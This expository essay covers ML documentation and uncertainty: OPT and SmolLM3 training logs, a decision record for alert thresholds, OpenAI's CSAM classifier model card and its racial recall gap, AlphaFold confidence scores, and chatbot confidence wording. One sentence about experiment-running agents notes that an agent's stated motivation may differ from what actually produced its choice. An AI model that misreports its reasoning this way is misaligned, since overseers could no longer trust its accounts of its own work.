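Meta released its language model OPT-175B in May 2022, together with the log its engineers wrote while keeping the training going. The log is 114 pages long and covers November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, according to *OPT-175B*, a web page of notes on the model. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* cites publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, as a reason for the release. The handbook *ML Engineering* (2024) lists the log among the best sources for learning how to deal with unstable training.

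*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper that accompanied the model, summarises the main interventions. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. When the loss shot up, the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continued with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller. They chose restart points from which the model's internal values would shrink rather than grow without limit. Early in training, they lowered the cap on the size of each adjustment from 1.0 to 0.3. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back.

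An outsider can use the OPT logbook to follow much of what the engineers did and why. The log also seems to contain reasons that the paper omits. For example, the paper reports that the model uses a function called ReLU between its layers. One reader's notes, *Lessons from OPT logbook*, explain that the team could not get an alternative, swish, to work well with the low-precision arithmetic it was using. On the forum Hacker News, another reader quoted an entry in which the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster".

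Other decisions are harder to recover. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text, that made training unstable in a smaller model "or were otherwise deemed unsuitable". Readers cannot tell from the paper whether a given part was excluded for its content or for its effect on training. The cloud provider appears in the log only as "CSP", though *OPT-175B* identifies it as Microsoft Azure from the names of tools in a companion log. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), a study of how the OPT models developed during training, had to skip a few saved versions of the models that were missing or corrupted, including one of the smallest model.

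Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a guide based on the training of SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights. The main run used 384 processors for about a month and covered 11 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. After about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was scoring worse than its predecessor had at the same stage, although the predecessor had only 1.7 billion weights. The loss was still falling, so it did not reveal the problem.

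The team had tested almost every other change, so it suspected the software that split the model across two processors. The team trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. The software had used the same random seed on both processors, so their starting weights were correlated. The team corrected this and restarted training from the beginning. The reset and debugging used 46,080 processor-hours, a sixth as many as the main run.

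The playbook also explains why the team rejected earlier research's recommendation that code make up 25% of the training data. In the team's tests, this share clearly lowered scores on English benchmarks. At 10%, the English scores were no better than with no code, but the team chose that share because it wanted a model that could write programs. A reader who saw only the final figure might have assumed that the team included code to improve the model's English.

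For the restart, an outsider can reconstruct the symptom, the suspected cause, the test and the corrected line of code. But the account gives no names or calendar dates, and it cannot fully describe all of the more than 100 smaller experiments. Hugging Face criticises research papers for "rosy retrospection", but describes its own text as an "organized story". The text contains errors that a dated log could settle. A table gives 15 days for one group of experiments while the text gives 20, and one comparison swaps the labels for the long and short runs. The page is dated October 2025 but describes the time of writing as early 2026, so the text must have changed since publication.

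The Meta log is closer to the events than the playbook, but it takes far more effort to read. The playbook's explanations of its choices are good, though they depend on what its authors remembered and selected. A decision record is meant to combine the strengths of both, since it is dated and written at the time but short enough for a stranger to understand.

### A decision record for an alert threshold

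The weighing of harms behind the ovarian tumour model's 10% threshold can be turned into a general rule about costs. Suppose a false alarm costs C_FP and a missed case costs C_FN, where FP stands for false positive and FN for false negative. Both costs are measured against making the right decision. If the system gives a case a probability p of being positive, and its scores are calibrated, then:

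- Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP.
- Not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN.

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN. Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the rule is to act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, as in the tumour example. The common default of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

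The record below applies the rule to an invented system that monitors a supermarket chain's water meters for leaks. It reuses the earlier hypothetical test, in which a system flagged 100 of 1,000 cases and caught 40 of the 50 positives. Here, each case is one store in one week.

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Title and date | Decision 14: score that sends a plumber to a store. March 4, 2026 |
| Status | Accepted; replaces decision 9, which set the threshold at 0.50 |
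| Context | A visit costs £200. A leak that nobody finds costs £2,000 on average. The model scores every store weekly. |
| Decision | Send a plumber when the score exceeds 0.10. |
| Reason | A false alarm wastes £200. A missed leak costs £1,800 more than a leak we find, because finding one also takes a visit. 200/(200 + 1,800) = 0.10. |
| Assumptions | Scores are calibrated. Leaks cost about the same in every store. Plumbers can make 100 visits per 1,000 store-weeks. |
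| Alternatives rejected | 0.50: 8 false alarms and 28 missed leaks in the test, costing £52,000. 0.05: 116 false alarms and 6 missed leaks, costing £34,000. A separate threshold for each store: too few leaks per store to check calibration. |
| Expected consequences | 60 false alarms and 10 missed leaks per 1,000 store-weeks, costing £30,000. Store managers will complain about needless visits. |
| Known uncertainty | The test had only 50 leaks. We caught 80% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 91%. Only 4 leaks had scores between 0.05 and 0.10, so the evidence against 0.05 is weak. |
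| Owner | Ana Ruiz, head of maintenance |
| Reopen if | Fewer than 60 of any 200 consecutive visits find a leak, the price of a visit or of water changes by a quarter, or a new model version goes live. |

The first condition for reopening the decision is mainly a check on the assumption about calibration. Judging by the test, about 80 of 200 visits should find a leak, and chance alone would rarely reduce this to below 60. If leaks became half as likely as the scores implied, only five of 100 stores with a score of 0.10 would have one. Visiting all 100 would waste £19,000 to save £9,000, and the right threshold would be 0.20.

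The chain can estimate both costs from its bills. If a missed case injures someone, the ratio can't be calculated from bills, so someone with the authority to decide it has to do so and sign for the decision.

### Objections to keeping such records

A common objection to decision records is that people tidy up their reasons afterwards. Hutchinson and colleagues point to clinical research, where data should be attributable to a person and recorded at the time. Notes made close to events can preserve doubts that a polished account would probably omit. For example, the open project Marin's notes on training a 32-billion-weight language model include the comment "I dunno why" about a jump in the loss that never fully settled back.

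Another reply is to make parts of the record checkable. Computers round numbers after each addition, so processors that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results. This normally prevents outsiders from repeating a training run exactly. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every operation and released the data, the code and a saved copy of the model for every 100 steps. Anyone can recompute a step on an ordinary computer and check whether the result matches to the last digit. One such machine could not replay the whole run, so many volunteers would have to share the work.

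This can expose hidden data or a false account of the training procedure, but it cannot confirm why the team chose that procedure or whether they abandoned other runs first. Safeguarding written reasons takes less work. On the day of a decision, the team can publish a hash of the record, a short code calculated from its text. If anyone edits the record later, it will no longer match the published code.

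The second objection is that records take time. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that careful work on data is often an unpaid addition to a full workload, and argue that employers should treat documentation as a main part of the job and reward it. The time needed also depends on how much a team records. A page on each decision that would be hard to reverse, or that could hurt someone, takes little time compared with the experiments behind it. For SmolLM3, experiments and debugging used 161,280 processor-hours, more than half as many as the main run. A successor who repeats a failed experiment because nobody recorded it can easily waste more time than the note would have taken to write.

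AI agents that run experiments can also keep the notes. *AutoTrainess* (2026) instructs an agent to add an entry after each round of work, giving its motivation, method, settings and analysis, and whether the round failed. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents maintain a playbook with a section on "confirmed losers". An early version recommended deeper networks, but after several did badly, the agent changed the entry to a warning that 14 or more layers were too deep for the 20 minutes available. Adding entries is safer than rewriting them, because a rewritten playbook may not show that the advice was once the opposite. An agent's stated motivation may also differ from what produced its choice.

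The third objection is that, in a lawsuit, a record of rejected alternatives may show that a company knew of a safer option. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. It cited evidence that Ford had learned of the danger through crash tests and had put off inexpensive fixes to save money. A threshold record that puts a price on injuries could look just as bad in court.

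Defenders of records can reply that test results, emails and witnesses would remain even if a company wrote no decision records, and that reasons recorded before an accident are more credible than those offered after it. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to document their main design choices. These replies are strongest for a company that made a defensible choice. A company that knowingly accepted a serious danger to save money has reason to fear an honest record, so voluntary records are likely to be least complete in the cases where investigators most need them.

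## OpenAI's model card for a child-abuse image classifier

Companies that make software to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) have published very little about how often it fails. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier for this purpose with a model card. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes it as the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free safety software for online services and was a partner in the launch, so it had an interest in welcoming the release.

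Online services look for child-abuse images in two main ways. Hash matching compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already verified, so it can't recognise new ones. Classifiers estimate how likely an image is to be abusive, even if nobody has seen it before. OpenAI's classifier also has a separate signal for whether an abusive image may be AI-generated. The company offers the tool free to organisations it has vetted.

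### What the card covers

OpenAI's (2026) model card has sections on the classifier's design, data, training, evaluation, intended uses and known limitations, much like the original model card template. Unlike the template, it also has sections on how OpenAI selected the launch version and on tests by outside companies.

Possessing child-abuse images is a crime in most countries, so outsiders cannot download the data and check it. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled material from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that runs the CyberTipline for reports of abuse. The card covers how OpenAI handled the data, what the dataset contains and how it removed duplicates. Copies of one image can circulate for years, and if some were in the training data and others in the test data, the classifier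 would score well by recognising images it was trained on.

It is useful for a buyer to know that OpenAI trained its classifier on confirmed abuse material, because some developers avoid such material by combining a nudity detector with software that estimates age, and the two approaches fail in different ways. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) report in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that an engineer comparing products typically can't find out which approach a supplier uses.

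The card separates offline from online evaluation. An offline evaluation uses a fixed set of labelled images that the developers kept out of training, so they can count the abuse images that the classifier misses. An online evaluation uses images from real users. Reviewers can check the images that the classifier flags, but they normally don't see the rest.

OpenAI intends the classifier to support human reviewers. According to ROOST, an organisation can get access only if it has a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST also lists some of the limitations OpenAI discloses: results are weaker for images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups, and OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

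### What 48% fewer flags means

OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. By its estimate, switching to the new classifier would cut the number of flagged images by 48% and still catch about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The change in precision follows from these two facts. If the existing tool flags N images, of which T are abusive, then:

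- Precision of the existing tool = T/N
- Precision of the new classifier = T/(0.52 × N) ≈ 1.9 × T/N

OpenAI also announced that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This is the same result expressed in another way.

Readers cannot calculate either tool's precision from the ratio. Suppose the existing tool flagged 10,000 images and the new classifier flagged 5,200. If each set contained 100 abusive images, precision would rise from 1% to 1.9%. If each contained 4,000, precision would rise from 40% to 77%. Reviewers would have 48% fewer images to look at in either case, which is valuable because the work can damage their mental health. But the number of harmless images flagged would fall from 9,900 to 5,100 in the first case and from 6,000 to 1,200 in the second.

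The comparison also does not show whether the two tools found the same images. Each may have caught some that the other missed. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), a news summary, adds that the images came from ChatGPT and that results on other services may differ.

Three early partners reported their own results, but each measured something different, so a buyer can't rank or average them. At fal, which hosts image-generation models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit, a content moderation company, measured recall and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in one category of drawn and animated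 images.

### Why precision depends on the base rate

Precision drops when positives are rarer, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, and abusive images are much rarer on some services than on others. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless images that the classifier flags. Then:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

A hypothetical service receives a million images, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier has a recall of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it catches 85 of the abusive images and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore receive about 1,085 images, of which 7.8% are abusive.

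The table keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate and changes only the base rate. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Abusive images per million | True flags | False flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 (a balanced test set) | 425,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 999 | 46% |
| 100 | 85 | 1,000 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 8 or 9 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

According to ROOST, OpenAI's card explains why a classifier's precision on real traffic can be very different from its precision on a held-out test set. A developer who advertised 99.9% precision would be right about the test set but would mislead almost every customer.

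Better recall would barely improve precision, which would be only 9% even if the classifier caught all 100 abusive images in the million. For half of the flags to be right at 85% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12,000. A service can reduce false alarms by raising its threshold, but it will then miss more abuse. A missed image may show a child who is still in danger, so a service may reasonably accept about 12 false flags for each true one if it has enough reviewers. Without reviewers, it could report about 12 innocent uploads to the authorities for each abusive one.

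The 15 missed images are much harder to count. They are among almost 999,000 images that the classifier did not flag, so a reviewer would have to look at about 67,000 of those, on average, to find one. Developers therefore usually measure recall on a test set.

### The gap in recall

OpenAI reported the classifier's performance by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, drew attention to the results by race. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of positive images tagged as Black, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card.

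The gap is 23 to 29 percentage points. Out of 1,000 positive images in each group, the classifier would miss 387 of those tagged as Black and between 97 and 155 of those in each other group, so it would miss images tagged as Black 2.5 to 4 times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that, if the test set is representative, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected.

An overall figure could easily have hidden this. If 10% of the positive images were tagged as Black and recall was 87% for the rest, overall recall would be 84%.

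Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the group was very small. With 50 independent images, the 95% margin of error around 61.3% would be about 14 points, much smaller than the gap. But images from past cases may not be independent. Fifty images of five children contain less information than 50 images of 50 children, so the number of separate cases matters as well as the number of images.

The racial tags are another source of doubt because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. The gap might come from skin tone, poor lighting, too few similar images in the training data, or some other difference between the cases in each group. Random mistakes in the tags would mix the groups together and tend to make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

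François and colleagues suggest that a service aware of the gap add safeguards or send more of the affected kinds of images to human reviewers. It would be hard to set a lower threshold only for Black children, because the service doesn't know a child's race when an image arrives. It would need another classifier to guess, and that classifier would make mistakes too. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more abuse in every group, but reviewers would also have to check more images that turn out to be harmless.

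### Why other developers publish so little

Rodriguez and colleagues think OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the disparity and should now investigate its causes and show improvement. They are not entirely neutral, since one of them, Margaret Mitchell, led the original model card proposal, and another, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST. But they publicised the card's most damaging figure eight days after the card's release, and anyone can check it against the card.

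They name fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle to disclosure, but argue that hiding a risk does not remove it. Publishing a recall of 61.3%, for example, means admitting that the classifier missed almost four in ten of the images in that group.

François and colleagues add an economic explanation. Fewer than five commercial classifiers detect previously unseen CSAM, and two of them, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, dominate the market. Buyers are few and find it costly to switch. Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, compete for users and can win trust by documenting their work. This may explain why most of those models have a card, but it doesn't explain how good the cards are, since the studies of Hugging Face found that popular models were no better documented than obscure ones.

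No developer wants to be the first to publish imperfect results, a problem that François and colleagues call a "tragedy of first movers". OpenAI is now in this position. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that other CSAM classifiers have similar biases, because researchers have found them in text moderation and image filtering. But no other developer has published a card, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their products do better or worse. A cautious buyer might reject OpenAI's classifier because of its disclosed gap and choose one with a larger, undisclosed gap.

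Some people object that publishing a classifier's weaknesses helps offenders avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that security specialists broadly agree that secrecy alone is a poor defence, because attackers find weaknesses anyway, and that several layers of protection are safer than one. The comparison with computer security is imperfect, because a software company can often fix a flaw before announcing it, whereas a gap in a classifier may last until the developer gets more training data. The objection is strong against publishing detailed descriptions of what a classifier misses, but much weaker against publishing recall by race, which helps those protecting children far more than it helps offenders.

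Even if every developer published a card, buyers could not directly compare the figures. A rival might report 75% recall for images tagged as Black because its test images were easier, or because it used a lower threshold and flagged many more harmless images. A fair comparison requires the same images, the same tags and the same false-alarm rate. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a verified test set on a closed server. Developers would submit their models and receive results by type of content and demographic group, without seeing the images. According to ROOST, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests in its card. ROOST has started its own research into the accuracy of detection tools.

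ROOST also uses its own software to put pressure on developers. Its review tool, Coop, displays a model card for every outside classifier it connects to. If a developer has supplied no information, customers see the empty fields.

### What the card leaves unexplained

The cause of the racial gap is still unknown. To find it, OpenAI or NCMEC could compare how many training images and separate cases each group has, measure recall by skin tone and image quality, and check whether the gap persists at other thresholds. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, probably perform differently. If one of these classifiers had a much smaller gap on the same test, the training data would be a likely cause.

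The 48% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing more about the "existing tool". OpenAI has said elsewhere that it uses its own models to detect possible abuse and also runs Thorn's classifier on uploaded content, so the baseline might be a competitor's product, an older OpenAI model or a combination. A 48% reduction would be more impressive against a leading commercial classifier than against an outdated internal one.

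The published figures do not show how much weight OpenAI gave the gap when it chose the launch version. Suppose OpenAI had rejected a version that caught 75% of the images tagged as Black but flagged twice as many harmless images overall. Rejecting it might have been reasonable if reviewers were already overwhelmed, but it would have been a judgement about whom to protect and how many false flags to accept. An outsider would need a decision record that included the rejected versions' results to assess that judgement.

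Recall by group also reflects only how much abuse the classifier misses. It does not show whose harmless family photographs the classifier flags most often, which matters to parents who could lose an account or be reported to the authorities if a reviewer makes a mistake.

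## Confidence shown with each answer, in AlphaFold and in chatbots

Recall and precision describe how a system performed across many test cases. Users cannot tell from them whether a particular answer is right, so some systems attach a measure of confidence to each output. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, provides numerical confidence scores with its predictions, including more than 200 million published structures. Chatbots express confidence mostly in words, if at all.

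### What AlphaFold's scores measure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, which usually folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the residues. Biologists use the shape to work out what the protein does, and chemists use it to look for drugs that bind to it. Both measure distances in ångströms (Å), and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

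AlphaFold 2, the version behind the published structures, gives each residue a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test. The test compares a prediction with a known structure. According to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* (2025), it measures the distances from a given atom to those within 15 Å of it in the known structure, then finds the share that the prediction preserves to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The score is the average of these four shares. Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and the prediction preserves 10, 14, 18 and 20 of the distances within the four limits. The shares are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, so the residue scores 77.5.

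Most proteins have no known structure to compare with, so AlphaFold has to estimate the score. In training, the developers used proteins whose structures experiments had already revealed, and could calculate the true score for every residue. They trained a separate part of the network to predict it, according to *Fold or flop*, a 2026 assessment of AlphaFold's predictions for all the proteins of various organisms. The standard display turns the scores into colours:

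| pLDDT | Colour | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 or more | Dark blue | Very high |
| 70 to 90 | Light blue | High |
| 50 to 70 | Yellow | Low |
| Below 50 | Orange | Very low; the region may have no fixed shape |

AlphaFold's pLDDT score estimates how well the predicted distances between a residue and its neighbours match the real ones, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance that the residue is in the right place. A score can be low because that stretch of protein has no fixed shape to predict, or because it has one that AlphaFold failed to find. The score alone does not distinguish these cases. *Reliable protein–protein docking with AlphaFold, Rosetta, and replica exchange* (2025) compared pLDDT with experimental structures of proteins before and after they bind to a partner, and concluded that the score helps to predict which parts of the chain are flexible.

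AlphaFold's other main score, the predicted aligned error, concerns pairs of residues. *Genome evolution of Kaposi sarcoma-associated herpesvirus (KSHV)* (2025) defines it as the expected distance, in ångströms, between the predicted and real positions of residue x when the predicted and real structures are aligned at residue y. The developers trained the network to estimate this error too, using proteins for which they could align the structures and measure it. A low value for two residues in different parts of a protein means that AlphaFold predicts their relative position with confidence, even if nobody has checked that position.

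### Two good halves and an unknown whole

Consider an invented protein of 250 residues. It has two compact parts, or domains, of 120 residues each, and a flexible linker of 10 residues between them. Every residue in the domains has a pLDDT of 93 and every residue in the linker has 45. The average is 91, which is in the "very high" band. The predicted aligned errors are as follows:

| Structures matched at a residue in | Expected error in domain A | Expected error in domain B |
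| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain A | 2 Å | 25 Å |
| Domain B | 25 Å | 2 Å |

AlphaFold has to put domain B somewhere, so the picture shows two dark blue domains side by side. In the real protein, domain B might face the other way or move around freely. The domains' relative position hardly affects pLDDT, because nearly all of a residue's neighbours within 15 Å belong to its own domain. A chemist could reasonably use the picture to study a pocket inside domain A, but a drug designed to fit between the two domains might target a gap that does not exist.

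### How often the confident parts are wrong

The most detailed evidence comes from *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023), which compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with the results of X-ray experiments. X-rays passing through a crystallised protein yield a map of where its electrons are, and scientists fit a model of the atoms to the map. Terwilliger and colleagues relied on 102 maps that they had calculated without using the models other scientists had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, so a mistake in a deposited model could not make a correct prediction look wrong.

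They also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its position in the deposited model. For comparison, they looked at pairs of deposited structures in which the same protein had formed different crystals.

| pLDDT | Median error | Share of errors above 2 Å |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
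| Same protein in two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score is informative, since errors grow as it falls. But in a chain of 300 residues that all score above 90, an average of about 30 would be off by more than 2 Å. These errors can occur together, as in one protein where six consecutive residues with very high confidence matched the map poorly. Some of the disagreement arises because proteins bend and neighbouring molecules in a crystal push on them. However, high-confidence predictions differed from the deposited models about twice as much as two crystals of the same protein differed from each other.

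Whether such errors matter depends on the task. Terwilliger and colleagues note that an error of 1.1 Å may have little effect on a study of how distantly related proteins evolved, where structures differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, but could ruin a prediction of how a drug binds. Because most errors are small and a few are very large, they also recommend reporting the median error and the share of positions that are badly wrong, rather than relying on a single average.

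Drug binding often depends on side chains, the parts of residues that stick out from the main chain. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains had a different arrangement from the deposited model, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the experimental map. Comparing two crystals of the same protein gave figures of 6% and 2%. Terwilliger and colleagues also checked the 733 residues that the original papers on these proteins named, often because of their function. Of these, 53 (also 7%) were incompatible with the map, so the predictions were no more reliable for the named residues than overall.

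DeepMind had published estimates that broadly agree with these results. In its own tests, pLDDT was as likely to be too high as too low, and its correlation with the true score was about 0.76. DeepMind also estimated that 7% of side chains would be substantially wrong where pLDDT was above 90, and 30% where it was between 70 and 90. The developers had therefore foreseen and measured this failure, and users who treated dark blue as proof were ignoring information that was already public.

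In the test sample, 86% of residues scored above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins, so the error rates for the lower bands are based on relatively few residues. AlphaFold 2 does not account for drugs, metal ions and other molecules that may be attached to the protein and change its shape, so a high score is no evidence about their effects.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can include many of these molecules and gives each atom a pLDDT score. Researchers mostly read its scores using the same bands, but the error rates in the table are for AlphaFold 2. A laboratory that applies those rates to AlphaFold 3 is assuming that they still hold. It should test this on structures that both programs could have got wrong, preferably ones determined after both were trained.

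### How researchers read the scores

Readers can encounter AlphaFold's guidance on confidence scores in papers by its users. *Computational modelling of the equine arteritis virus GP5/M Dimer* (2026), which uses AlphaFold 3, describes scores above 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy and good enough for studying individual side chains. It describes the main chain as reliable from 70 to 90. Between 50 and 70, it describes the local coils and strands as likely to be right but their arrangement as uncertain. The claim about scores above 90 is too strong if AlphaFold 3 resembles its predecessor, which got some high-confidence side chains clearly wrong.

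AlphaFold's files can also mislead users because they store pLDDT in the column that experimental structures use for the B-factor, a measure of how blurred an atom's position is. A high pLDDT indicates confidence, but a user who reads it as a B-factor would take it as a warning. According to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), the two main software packages for crystallography convert pLDDT into an estimated B-factor when they import a prediction, but other programs may display the raw numbers.

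The horse virus paper and *Development of GFP-expressing infectious clones for PRRSV using TAR cloning* (2025), a study of a pig virus, both coloured high-confidence regions red and low-confidence regions blue. They explain their colours in the text, but someone who knows AlphaFold's usual colours and looks only at the pictures could mistake the least reliable parts for the most reliable.

The pig virus study also says that pTM, AlphaFold's score for the whole structure, runs from 0 to 100, when it runs from 0 to 1. *Characterization of the Mos10 (Vps60) ESCRT-III complex* (2026), a study of yeast proteins, uses the correct scale and explains that a pTM above 0.5 suggests the overall shape may be right. A reader who thought the scale ran to 100 would take 0.5 for a very poor score. The yeast study is also a good example of record-keeping. It names the web service, gives the prediction date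 and the protein sequence identifiers, and explains what each colour means, so another laboratory can find out what the researchers saw.

### What people infer from a chatbot's words

A language model also calculates probabilities that can serve as a measure of confidence. It uses them to choose each next word or part of a word, and a developer can use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. Chatbot users normally see only the answer.

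Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much this matters. For multiple-choice questions in fields such as science and the humanities, they recorded the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gave to the four options. For short trivia questions, they asked a version of GPT-4o whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They then showed people the questions and the models' explanations, but not the probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The main experiments had 301 participants, all in the United States.

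One way to score such judgements is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (n/N) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose a user is 90% confident in 60 answers, and 36 of them are right. The user is 60% confident in another 40, and 20 of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 points.

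Judgements with a low error may still not be useful. If 56 of 100 answers are right, a user could get an error of zero by giving every answer a 56% chance. Steyvers and colleagues therefore compared people and models on how well their confidence matched accuracy and how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

In the first experiment, people who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. In the second, the researchers had the models write each explanation in nine versions, combining three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. Both gaps narrowed when people saw the version whose wording matched the model's probability.

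The questions were harder for the models than those they would usually get. The researchers had chosen them to span different levels of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Most participants also lacked the expertise to judge the answers themselves. People asking about a subject they know well might be less easily impressed by a long explanation.

The choice of phrase has a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In an experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", although a developer might use the two phrases interchangeably. Even with the neutral "I would answer it's", people relied on 68% of answers. Every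 figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences may be due to chance.

A chatbot's confident wording is dangerous if it doesn't track accuracy. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that when language models of the time were prompted to express confidence, 47% of their confident answers were wrong on average. It also found a possible cause in the human preference ratings that developers use to train models. Raters were biased against texts that expressed uncertainty, so training on their ratings could teach a model to sound sure.

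### Expressing doubt at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether expressions of doubt help people make better decisions. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group had no AI system. The other three saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. One of these three groups saw no expressions of doubt. Another saw phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" on half of the answers, and the last saw impersonal versions such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". All participants could consult any other source.

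The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong. Even so, people who saw the first-person phrases agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly than those who saw no doubt. In an exploratory analysis, they also appeared to accept fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. The impersonal phrases had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Developers therefore have less reason to choose the impersonal wording, though it may still be useful.

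To produce this gain, the phrases must have led at least some people to think harder or check elsewhere. The system was right half the time, so someone who rejected its answers at random would still be right half the time on average.

The same phrases could do harm in a more accurate system. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time. A user who accepts a random 90% of its answers, and takes the opposite of the rest, will be right 82% of the time. If random expressions of doubt reduce acceptance to 70%, the user will be right only 66% of the time. Expressions of doubt can help in such a system only if they appear mainly on wrong answers, or if users check the answers that contain them.

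### Prediction sets

A system can also show its uncertainty by giving several possible answers. A method called conformal prediction chooses how many to give, and guarantees how often the right one will be among them. The usual version works as follows:

1. Take n cases with known answers that the developers did not use in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one an error score, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
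3. Choose the share of misses to allow, α. Sort the error scores from smallest to largest and find the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose error score is no higher than q.

With 99 calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th score, since 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the system lists every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. It lists dog and wolf for a photograph that the model rates as 60% dog, 25% wolf and 10% fox, and only cat for one rated 97% cat.

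The guarantee comes from ranking the error scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest calibration score, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds even for a poor model, although its sets will be large.

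If new cases differ from the calibration cases, the guarantee no longer holds. A hospital that buys a new scanner may no longer get 90% coverage, and the lists will not necessarily grow longer as a sign of the problem. Coverage is also guaranteed only on average, so it can be much lower for some groups of patients, as with the recall of OpenAI's image classifier.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested whether such lists help people, using a preregistered randomised experiment. The researchers compared conformal sets, whose length varies with the model's uncertainty, with sets of a fixed length. Both came from the same model and contained the right answer equally often, so any difference had to come from the variation in length. People classified more cases correctly with the conformal sets. The researchers told participants the coverage guarantee. They also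 drew the test cases from the same source as the calibration cases, a condition that may not hold once a system is in use.

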